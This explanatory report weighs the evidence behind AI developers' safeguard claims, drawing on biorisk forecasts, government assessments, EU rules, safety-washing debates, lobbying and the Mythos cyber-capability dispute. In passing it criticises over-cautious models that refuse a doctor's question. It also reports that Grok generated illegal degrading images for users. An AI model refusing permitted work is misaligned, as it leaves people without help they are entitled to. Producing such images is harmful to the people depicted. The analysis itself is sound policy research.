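Forecasts can supply some of the missing inputs. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters on the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if language models gained several specified abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

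The increase of 1.2 percentage points corresponds to at least 1,200 expected deaths a year. Safeguards that removed 95% of the added risk would leave 60 of those deaths, and safeguards that removed 60% would leave 480. These are averages over many possible years, nearly all of which would have no such epidemic, so no record of past events could show which block rate was right.

Experiments can improve the forecasts a little. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes a randomised trial of whether access to language models improved people's laboratory skills. After seeing the results, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of a large outbreak in 2028, and their estimates moved closer together. The forecasters also predicted that if a future trial found a fivefold improvement from using a model,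 the likelihood of an outbreak would roughly double. If they are right, substituting the laboratory result directly for *p* in the formula would overstate the increase in risk.

### How public assessments treat developers' claims

Public bodies that assess generative AI have mostly declined to quantify the effect of safeguards. In October 2024 GAO, the congressional investigators who later ran the covert tests of four chatbots, published a technology assessment of how companies develop generative AI. GAO selected companies partly because they had made safety commitments to the White House, then interviewed them and read their documents. The assessment lists common practices such as red-teaming, monitoring and safety policies, but states that GAO "did not evaluate the efficacy of these practices".

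GAO explained why it could not evaluate whether one safeguard, the selection and cleaning of training data, worked. Developers said they followed their privacy and safety policies in this process, but they treated the details as proprietary. The assessment lists safeguards but does not provide a value for *b* that a reader could use in a cost-benefit calculation.

A second assessment, published in April 2025, covered effects on people and the environment. GAO called the benefits unclear and concluded that it was difficult to make definitive statements about the risks, partly because the technology was changing quickly and partly because developers did not disclose some key technical information. More disclosure would solve only part of the problem, because even the designers of these systems "do not fully understand how the systems generate outputs", according to the full report as quoted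 by MeriTalk.

GAO's restraint is better than repeating companies' claims as findings, but decision-makers still have to choose. Leaving *b* blank can skew their decision if readers substitute the developer's figure or zero. GAO could have given a range or calculated how effective the safeguards would have to be for the benefits to exceed the harm.

The International AI Safety Report 2026 goes further by judging each type of safeguard in words. For example, it describes content filters as very effective at reducing accidental harm and misuse, but vulnerable to some attacks. It also says that evidence of how well safeguards work across real uses is limited and that developers differ widely in how much they share. Some of its evidence comes from the developers themselves. For instance, its chart showing that hidden-instruction attacks have become less successful uses rates that developers reported.

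Verbal ratings can't settle a case like the worked example, where filters with block rates of 60% and 95% might both count as effective. The review doesn't try to settle such cases and, as Inside Privacy points out, makes no specific policy recommendations. It does find that when a developer decides before a release that the remaining risk is acceptable, no established mechanism exists for anyone else to validate the decision.

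The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI partly fills this gap for the companies that sign it. Under the text in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a company must describe and justify its criteria for acceptable risk, including a series of risk tiers. Before putting a model on the market, it must identify and analyse the risks and decide whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it must add safeguards and reassess the risks.

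The law firm Gilbert + Tobin explains that the company must also work out how far its safeguards lower the risk and include a safety margin for gaps in its testing. Suppose the company in the worked example will accept at most $50 million in harm. At the claimed 95% block rate, residual harm is $25 million, so the product passes. But it would fail if the true rate were below 90%, and a company that could not rule that out would have to improve its safeguards or its evidence. Uncertainty therefore counts against the developer, which gives it a reason to test more thoroughly.

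Each company still proposes its own criteria, so it could set a generous limit and pass the test easily. The strictness of the test depends largely on whether officials challenge the company's justification. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could demand information and access to models. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter doubted that the Commission had enough people for the job, and supported expanding its AI safety unit to 100 staff.

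### Costs that no output safeguard touches

Even a safeguard that blocked every harmful answer would not reduce some costs. A chatbot uses electricity whether its answer is dangerous or harmless, and a filter uses slightly more. GAO cites an estimate that data centres used about 4% of US electricity in 2022 and could use 6% in 2026. GAO could not say how much of this was due to generative AI, because companies generally do not report their energy and water use in detail.

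Job losses are similar because they can also result from the product working as intended. A model that drafts adequate advertising copy may replace a junior copywriter without producing any harmful text. The International AI Safety Report 2026 found signs of falling demand for early-career workers in some occupations, including writing, though economists disagreed about how large the eventual effect would be.

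An output filter can stop a model from reproducing a page of a copyrighted novel, but the developer has already copied the novel to train the model. If that copying wronged the author, blocking the output doesn't undo the wrong. In its 2024 assessment, GAO found that developers had not disclosed how much copyrighted material their training data contained, so nobody outside the companies could estimate the cost.

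These costs belong in a separate term that is not multiplied by (1 − *b*). In the worked example, adding $160 million of them would turn the $155 million gain at a 95% block rate into a loss, and even perfect safeguards would leave a gain of only $20 million. Conclusive proof of a developer's safeguard claim would then do little to show whether the product was worth having.

### Estimates that leave the safeguards out

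Critics can make the opposite mistake by estimating harm from a model with its safeguards switched off. Such an estimate describes what a successful bypass could release, but it overstates the harm from the product customers use. In the worked example, someone who ignored safeguards would count $500 million of harm and reject a chatbot that, with a 95% block rate, brings a net gain of $155 million.

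Testing the wrong version of a product can cause the same error, though less obviously. A researcher who sends prompts directly to a model may bypass protections that the public app adds. The Media Ecosystem Observatory's *Online Harms AI Audit* (2026), from McGill University in Canada, tested the consumer versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI. Its results should reflect ordinary users' exposure better than a test of the bare models would, but they don't cover products that businesses build on those models.

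Treating every harmful answer as a harm inflates the total far more. If all 2,000 attempts in the example succeeded, the damage would be $100 billion instead of $500 million. Attackers also have to obtain materials, avoid mistakes and escape notice, and some protections are outside the chatbot. A company that screens orders for synthetic DNA can stop a biological attack even after every filter has failed. Clymer and colleagues point out that their model can include such measures as a lower chance of success or less damage per success.

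Evidence for the early warnings about AI and biological weapons was often weak. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) reviewed the research and judged it to be at an early stage, often speculative and limited in its methods. Models have improved greatly since then, so the review doesn't show that today's risk is low, but it is a reason to check what an alarming estimate measured. Goldstein and Sastry write more generally in *The PPOu Framework* that it is often unclear whether concerns about malicious use misjudge the likelihood or severity of harm.

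Overstating the risk also harms people. A developer that assumes the worst about every input may refuse a doctor's question or withhold a useful model. Clymer and colleagues warn that overly cautious evaluations risk "crying wolf". If the predicted harm repeatedly fails to appear, officials may pay less attention to later estimates, even accurate ones.

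## Whether safety announcements deflect wider concerns

Some critics argue that even accurate announcements about safeguards can do harm by drawing attention or regulation away from wider harms. For example, lawmakers who hear about a company's excellent filter might stop asking where its training data came from. This argument differs from a charge of safety-washing (a term derived from greenwashing), which is that a company presents itself as safer than its conduct warrants, for example by advertising a useless filter.

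Much of the debate is about companies' motives, which outsiders can rarely establish. The effects of announcements are easier to test. An executive's warning about an engineered epidemic may draw attention away from a debate about wages even if the executive is sincere, and a deliberate attempt to distract people may fail. Showing an effect requires some idea of what would have happened without the announcement. Critics make four claims, and each needs different evidence.

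| Claim | What would show it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Announcements narrow "safety" to what a model says or does | Attention to omitted harms, such as job losses, falls after announcements | Attention to both kinds of harm rises together |
| They ward off binding rules | Lawmakers drop or weaken a rule because voluntary safeguards exist | Lawmakers turn the safeguards into legal duties |
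| They shift responsibility to users | Courts or regulators blame users for harm the developer could easily have prevented | Plaintiffs use the announcements against the developer |
| Warnings of extreme danger advertise the product | Later tests find less danger than the company described, and customers buy because of the warning | Tests confirm the warning, and the company gives up sales because of it |

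### What the word "safety" leaves out

Chen (2023), policy director at the US research organisation Data & Society, argues in *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”* that the word “safety” limits which remedies people consider. If campaigners accept “safe AI” as the goal, he writes, they may be left asking for audits, evaluations and risk mitigation. They then have little room to challenge the constant data collection and the decline in workers' power that he thinks make AI profitable.

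Chen borrows a parallel from political scientist Naomi Murakawa. The Truman administration presented protecting Black Americans from white mobs as a right to safety from "lawless violence". Reformers then focused on modernising the police, and violence that followed proper procedure became harder to challenge. Chen agrees that AI should be safe and acknowledges that President Biden's 2023 order on "safe" AI dealt with harms in housing, work and education. He therefore objects more to the remedies than to the topics covered.

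In AlgoSoc's *‘Safety Washing’ at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology accuses OpenAI of fighting creative workers over copyright, treating its data labellers abysmally and hiding its energy use. He also argues that making a model's output more reliable does not necessarily make it safe, because harm arises from how the model interacts with people and other systems. Dobbe is right that output filters cannot prevent some harms, as the worked example in the previous section showed, but this does not show that safety announcements make people overlook those harms.

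In *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026) examined OpenAI's public language from December 2015 to July 2025. They counted how often 75 groups of related words appeared in 424 articles from the company's website and in its research publications, and read the articles that mentioned ethics. In 2024, "safe" and related words appeared 687 times on the website and "risk" 386 times, but "ethics" appeared only seven times. Of the 424 articles, 16 (3.8%) contained any form of the word. The article that used it most announced a new compliance officer whose previous job title included the word.

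Wilfley and colleagues conclude that OpenAI absorbed ethics into a vocabulary of safety and alignment, at the expense of questions about justice. Their word counts are better evidence that the vocabulary changed than that OpenAI neglected those questions. OpenAI uses "safety" for its work on suicide and child abuse as well as on weapons, and an article can discuss job losses without mentioning ethics. Counts can also mislead when a word has a technical meaning. "Policy" appeared 143 times in 2017, mostly because machine-learning researchers use it to mean a program's strategy. Wilfley and colleagues noticed this by examining the surrounding words, but their main figures do not show how many articles discussed wages, copyright or energy.

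In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched technical documents from 2022 to 2025 for keywords related to particular harms. The documents covered seven model families, including GPT, Claude and Gemini. Developers regularly considered discrimination, harmful content, malicious use and false information, but paid much less attention to addiction and to deskilling, the loss of abilities that people hand over to AI. One study the paper cites found that doctors performed colonoscopies less well after regularly working with an AI assistant.

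Academic research had the same gap. The number of safety papers at the leading AI conferences grew from about 600 in 2022 to more than 2,000 in 2025. Only ten of the roughly 18,000 papers presented in 2025 concerned cognitive and mental health, and the search found none on deskilling. Even if all ten counted as safety papers, they would make up about 0.5% of that year's safety papers.

This is good evidence that researchers and developers neglect some harms, but weaker evidence that announcements caused the neglect. Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest five causes: legal duties, commercial incentives, the difficulty of identifying some harms, the appeal of quick results, and industry's influence over universities. They say the list relies heavily on their own perceptions. Several of these causes could lead to neglect without anyone trying to distract attention. For example, a lost skill may take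 years to measure, while a researcher can label an offensive sentence in seconds. False information was also the dominant topic of safety research at a conference that welcomes critical work on AI, so even researchers with little reason to follow companies' priorities seem to make similar choices.

The study leaves out economic and environmental harms, so it cannot test Chen's and Dobbe's main examples. The situation it describes for mental health has also changed somewhat, because OpenAI began publishing figures on emotional reliance in October 2025, near the end of the period studied. A company can evidently widen its definition of safety when a harm becomes hard to ignore.

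### Whether alarming warnings crowd out other worries

Critics also complain that talk of human extinction distracts people from existing harms. *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes a *Nature* editorial that urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The editorial's argument assumes that concern about one danger reduces concern about another.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested that assumption with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Depending on the experiment, everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely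 those outcomes were, or how much they would matter.

Headlines about AI causing human extinction raised participants' ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about present harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. Participants in every group still considered those harms more likely than a catastrophe.

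In the second experiment, however, people who had read the extinction headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The researchers had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and about three of those would pass an uncorrected 5% test by chance even if the headlines had no effect. After they corrected for this, the p-value was 0.051, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. The larger third experiment found a change of 0.11 points in the opposite direction, small enough for chance to explain.

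The experiments are strong evidence that reading about extinction does not make individuals stop caring about present harms. In a University of Zurich announcement, Hoes concluded that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. But the participants read alarming news, while most safety announcements are reassuring. Someone who reads that ChatGPT now protects teenagers might worry less about chatbots in general, a possibility the experiments did not test.

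The experiments also measured individual opinions rather than the priorities of institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, notes that they leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. These are more likely to involve a trade-off, because a parliamentary committee with time for only one hearing has to choose between bioweapons and wages, while a voter can worry about both. Researchers could look for displacement in institutions by comparing hearings, grants and staff assignments before and after major announcements.

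### Safeguards as an argument against rules

Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, explain how protective technology can also help a company avoid or shape regulation. They build on the legal scholar Tim Wu's 2003 study of how the designers of file-sharing software tried to get around copyright law. Wu distinguished avoiding an existing law from changing what the law will require.

Yew and Judge's examples of avoidance mostly concern privacy. Some techniques train a model on data that stays on users' devices, so the developer never sees it. In 2021 Google told the EU that such techniques could make it impossible for some systems to "demonstrate compliance with dataset requirements" in the draft AI Act. These techniques may protect users' privacy, but they also make it harder for a regulator to inspect the data.

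Their main example of changing future law is AI model testing. Developers describe their tests as rigorous enough to support voluntary safety frameworks, but the science of testing as too young to support detailed legislation. They then fund more research, which makes the voluntary system look more credible and gives lawmakers another reason to wait. In a 2024 letter about a Californian safety bill, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that this immaturity was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early".

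The two positions may be compatible. A test may be good enough to guide a company that can revise its rules next month, but too uncertain to write into a law that takes years to amend. If a test is too immature to support a legal threshold, however, the public also has less reason to trust a decision to release a model based on its results. Immature science is a good argument against writing a particular test score into law, but a poor one against requiring companies to publish their results, report accidents or admit auditors.

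Yew and Judge show how a safeguard could serve a second purpose, without arguing that the protective technologies fail or that companies necessarily misdescribe them. They do not measure how often lawmakers changed course because of a safeguard. For example, Google asked the EU to exempt open-source software, and the final AI Act includes a partial exemption. This sequence suggests a link, but does not show that the request caused the exemption.

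California and the EU have recently turned voluntary safety frameworks into legal duties, which is evidence against the claim that safety announcements prevent binding rules. Yet the Californian law largely lets each company write the framework it must follow, so the industry's earlier choices still influence what the law requires. This influence is closer to what Yew and Judge mean by shaping regulation than to preventing it.

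Governments also have reasons unrelated to safeguards for avoiding regulation. Chalkidis and Søgaard quote the US government's 2025 AI plan, which calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Officials who want their country to lead in AI may loosen the rules whether or not they believe the companies' promises. Deflection is clearer when officials accept an announcement in place of evidence, as some did when they praised X's limits on Grok before anyone had tested them. Relying on announcements is also risky because a company can withdraw a voluntary promise, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause.

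### OpenAI's child-safety campaign in California

In October 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a California bill that would have strengthened protections for children who use chatbots. Common Sense Media, the nonprofit that later tested ChatGPT for Teens, had sponsored the bill. The next month its founder, Jim Steyer, filed a ballot initiative to put the protections directly to voters. OpenAI responded with a competing initiative.

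The two organisations announced a compromise in January 2026, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. Several advocacy groups objected in an open letter that it would shield AI companies from liability and undermine age verification. After Common Sense Media met with opponents of the initiative in February, the sponsors put it on hold and began negotiating with the legislature. A new political committee, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition, supported that effort. OpenAI pledged $10 million to it and, as of April, was its only funder.

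The San Francisco Standard reported that early emails inviting child-safety groups to support the ballot initiative did not mention OpenAI's involvement. In March the coalition asked some of the same groups to endorse its priorities, and some again said they had not known how large the company's role was. At least two groups withdrew after learning about the money. The newspaper called the priorities "vague but fairly uncontroversial".

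OpenAI's decision to file a rival initiative is better evidence of an attempt to shape regulation than anything in its safeguard announcements. A company that wanted the strictest protections could have supported Steyer's version. But a company can also oppose a proposal because it is badly drafted, and OpenAI did commit to supporting some legislation. The lack of disclosure is harder to defend, because a parents' group will examine a proposal less sceptically if it seems to come from an independent coalition than if it comes from a company the law would regulate.

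The effect on the law is less clear. Voters might have rejected Steyer's original initiative, or a court might have struck it down. The compromise ended the contest between the two initiatives, but opponents were still able to stop the compromise from going forward on its original terms. Common Sense Media still criticised OpenAI despite their partnership, as in its verdict on ChatGPT for Teens. OpenAI introduced parental controls just before Newsom's veto, but the timing alone does not show that they influenced him. Researchers could trace the campaign's influence by comparing successive drafts of the legislation with OpenAI's proposals and checking which protections disappeared.

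### Companies that ask for rules

Some developers now request binding regulation, which counts against the claim that they talk about safety to prevent it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, Amodei proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside AI companies. Under his proposal, the government could block risky training, and a company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He still opposed a general pause.

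This goes well beyond Amodei's 2024 warning against legislating too early. The two positions can be consistent if the danger has grown and the tests have improved, but anyone who cites the 2024 letter as Anthropic's view should also cite the newer proposal. According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk had backed Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown.

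In the same article, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the industry it is supposed to control. He accuses developers of using safety to obtain rules, which is nearly the reverse of the deflection argument, since Yew and Judge describe how developers can use safety to avoid rules. Both charges could be true of different rules, because a company may welcome a requirement that burdens its rivals and resist one that threatens its own product.

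The charge of regulatory capture is plausible where compliance has a large fixed cost. If assessments and outside tests cost $20 million a year, they would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company that earns $20 billion, but 4% of the revenue of one that earns $500 million. Lawmakers can reduce this advantage by exempting smaller developers, as California does for its strictest duties. Some of Amodei's proposals would also seriously restrict the leading companies. A government with the power to block training could use it against Anthropic, and the leading companies would probably reach the dangerous thresholds first.

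The waiting period would do less to change who is ahead. If one developer is three months ahead of another and both must wait 60 days after reaching the same level, the second will still be three months behind. The rule could protect a leader's position while giving everyone more time to test models. Even if Anthropic benefits, the rule would be regulatory capture only if the extra safety did not justify the delay.

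A general request for regulation commits a company to little. In 2023, Dobbe accused OpenAI of publicly asking politicians for rules while privately lobbying against them. Outsiders can learn more from how a company responds to a specific bill, including the amendments it requests and the groups it funds. Amodei's proposals are specific enough for this test. The deflection argument would be stronger if Anthropic opposed a well-drafted bill containing them, and weaker if it spent money to pass one that also constrained Anthropic.

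### Who gets the blame

Many announcements describe safety as a contest with "bad actors". The argument about responsibility is that this framing attributes harm only to misuse, so the developer appears to be helping to stop it, and its decision to build and sell the product is overlooked. X gave the crudest version of this framing in January 2026, when it blamed users for the illegal images that Grok had made for them. Yew and Judge add that automated safety checks can make it unclear who should answer for a failure.

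*Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2025) looked for this pattern in the annual reports that public companies file with the US financial regulator. False or incomplete statements in these reports can lead to fines and lawsuits, so companies write them more carefully than press releases. Across more than 30,000 reports covering 2020 to 2024, the share of companies that mentioned AI among their risks rose from 4% to over 43%.

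Two researchers separately labelled 444 sentences about AI risks from 50 companies, including the ten largest listed American technology firms, and agreed 93% of the time on whether a sentence concerned a risk to society. The large technology firms often attributed such risks to other people's misuse and rarely acknowledged their own part in creating them. Meta, for example, warned that it might lack "insight into, or control over" what third parties did with AI.

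None of the 50 companies mentioned job losses or environmental harm caused by AI. This is the most direct evidence here that corporate documents omit the subjects critics care about, but the law explains much of the omission. It requires the reports to cover significant risks to the company and its investors, and a model that puts translators out of work may benefit shareholders. The same rule affects how other harms appear. Companies did discuss intellectual property, but the researchers classed it as a legal risk because companies could be sued over it, whereas an author would describe the same copying as a loss.

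The paper did not count how often companies shifted responsibility, so its finding that they often do is a judgement. OpenAI and Anthropic were not in the sample, and the ten large firms included Netflix and Tesla, which are not mainly known for selling chatbots. Some risks also do come from third parties. When a criminal uses a model to write fraudulent emails, the criminal deserves most of the blame, even if the developer could have done more.

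A developer's responsibility for a harm is better judged by how easily it could have prevented the harm than by the language of its reports. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused the requests for degrading images that Grok fulfilled, so blaming Grok's users does not excuse its maker. Safeguard announcements can even make it harder for a developer to shift blame. Virginia is using X's statements against Musk's companies in court, which it could not do if X had promised nothing. If Virginia loses because the court holds users alone responsible, the critics will have a strong example of deflection.

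### Danger as advertising

A writer in Undark, a science magazine, asks why the people who profit from AI lead the calls to focus on its threat to humanity. One answer the writer gives is that warning about a hypothetical threat requires less sacrifice than dealing with immediate harms. A warning may also make the product look more impressive, since a model that could endanger the world must be very capable.

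Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos Preview is a good test because the company made specific claims that outsiders could partly check. Through *Project Glasswing* (2026), announced on 7 April, Anthropic gave the model to selected organisations so they could find and repair weaknesses in their software before attackers found them. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* lists Microsoft, Google, Apple and JPMorgan Chase among the recipients, and reports that German banks consulted the authorities about the risks.

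In a passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, Anthropic said it did not plan to make the Preview generally available. It wanted better safeguards first, so that it could eventually release models of the same class safely. Willison found the risks credible and the delay reasonable. Others suspected a sales pitch, including a sceptic quoted in Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* who thought Anthropic was "planting seeds in the hype garden". The sceptic complained that the company was describing a powerful model that people could not evaluate for themselves. The objection is fair, because fewer people can check whether a model is dangerous when access to it is restricted.

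Some outsiders did get access, including the British government's AI Security Institute. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* called the model a "step up" over earlier ones and reported significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. The journalist Tom Quinn pointed out that the testers could not determine whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Rob Wiblin, who had himself made an alarming video about Mythos, put the chance that people had exaggerated its abilities at "50/50".

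Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) reviewed the public evidence and distinguished finding a weakness in software from writing an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the weakness. An attacker needs both abilities, and Anthropic had claimed a leap in both.

Epoch AI combined about 15 sets of exploit tests into one index and compared Mythos with the trend since early 2025. Mythos was about seven months ahead of that trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five. The intervals overlap, but Epoch AI also found large gaps between the two models on newer, harder tests. Some sceptics had concluded that the models were equal from results for an early version of Mythos, or from tests on which both models scored near the maximum.

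The evidence on finding weaknesses was less clear. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that roughly 50 initial partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free use of its models, so the partners were searching much harder than before. An older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. In curl, a heavily checked piece of software, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The project's leader saw no evidence that it outperformed earlier tools.

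Epoch AI could not say how much better Mythos was than older models at finding flaws, because it had no fair comparison in which both were given the same code and the same budget. It did think Mythos raised fewer false alarms and judged severity better, and it concluded that the model's abilities were not "just 'hype'". Anthropic's warning was therefore well founded for exploits but unproven for finding flaws, so it held up better than the sceptics expected. The British institute's December test of two OpenAI models, described earlier, also supported the general warning.

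The speed of the wider release gave critics another argument. On 9 June, nine weeks after the restricted release, Anthropic began selling Fable 5, which uses the same underlying model as Mythos 5. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Fable 5 cost twice as much as the company's Opus models. A customer might wonder what had changed since April if the danger was so great then. Anthropic's explanation was that Fable 5 hands risky requests to a weaker model, which is consistent with its April statement that wider access would depend on better safeguards. But this explanation holds only if the safeguards are good enough, and a company with an expensive product ready to sell has a strong incentive to decide that they are.

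The restriction also cost Anthropic nine weeks of general sales and a great deal of computing, which makes advertising less convincing as a complete explanation. But it also drew the attention of banks and governments, and some of the world's largest companies learned to use the model. A sincere warning and a successful advertisement would look much the same here. Sales data might help to distinguish them, for example if customers with no interest in security bought Fable 5 because they had read about the danger. To make its next warning more believable, a company could specify in advance how far the new model should outperform the old one on the same budget, and let an outside tester publish the result on the day of the announcement.
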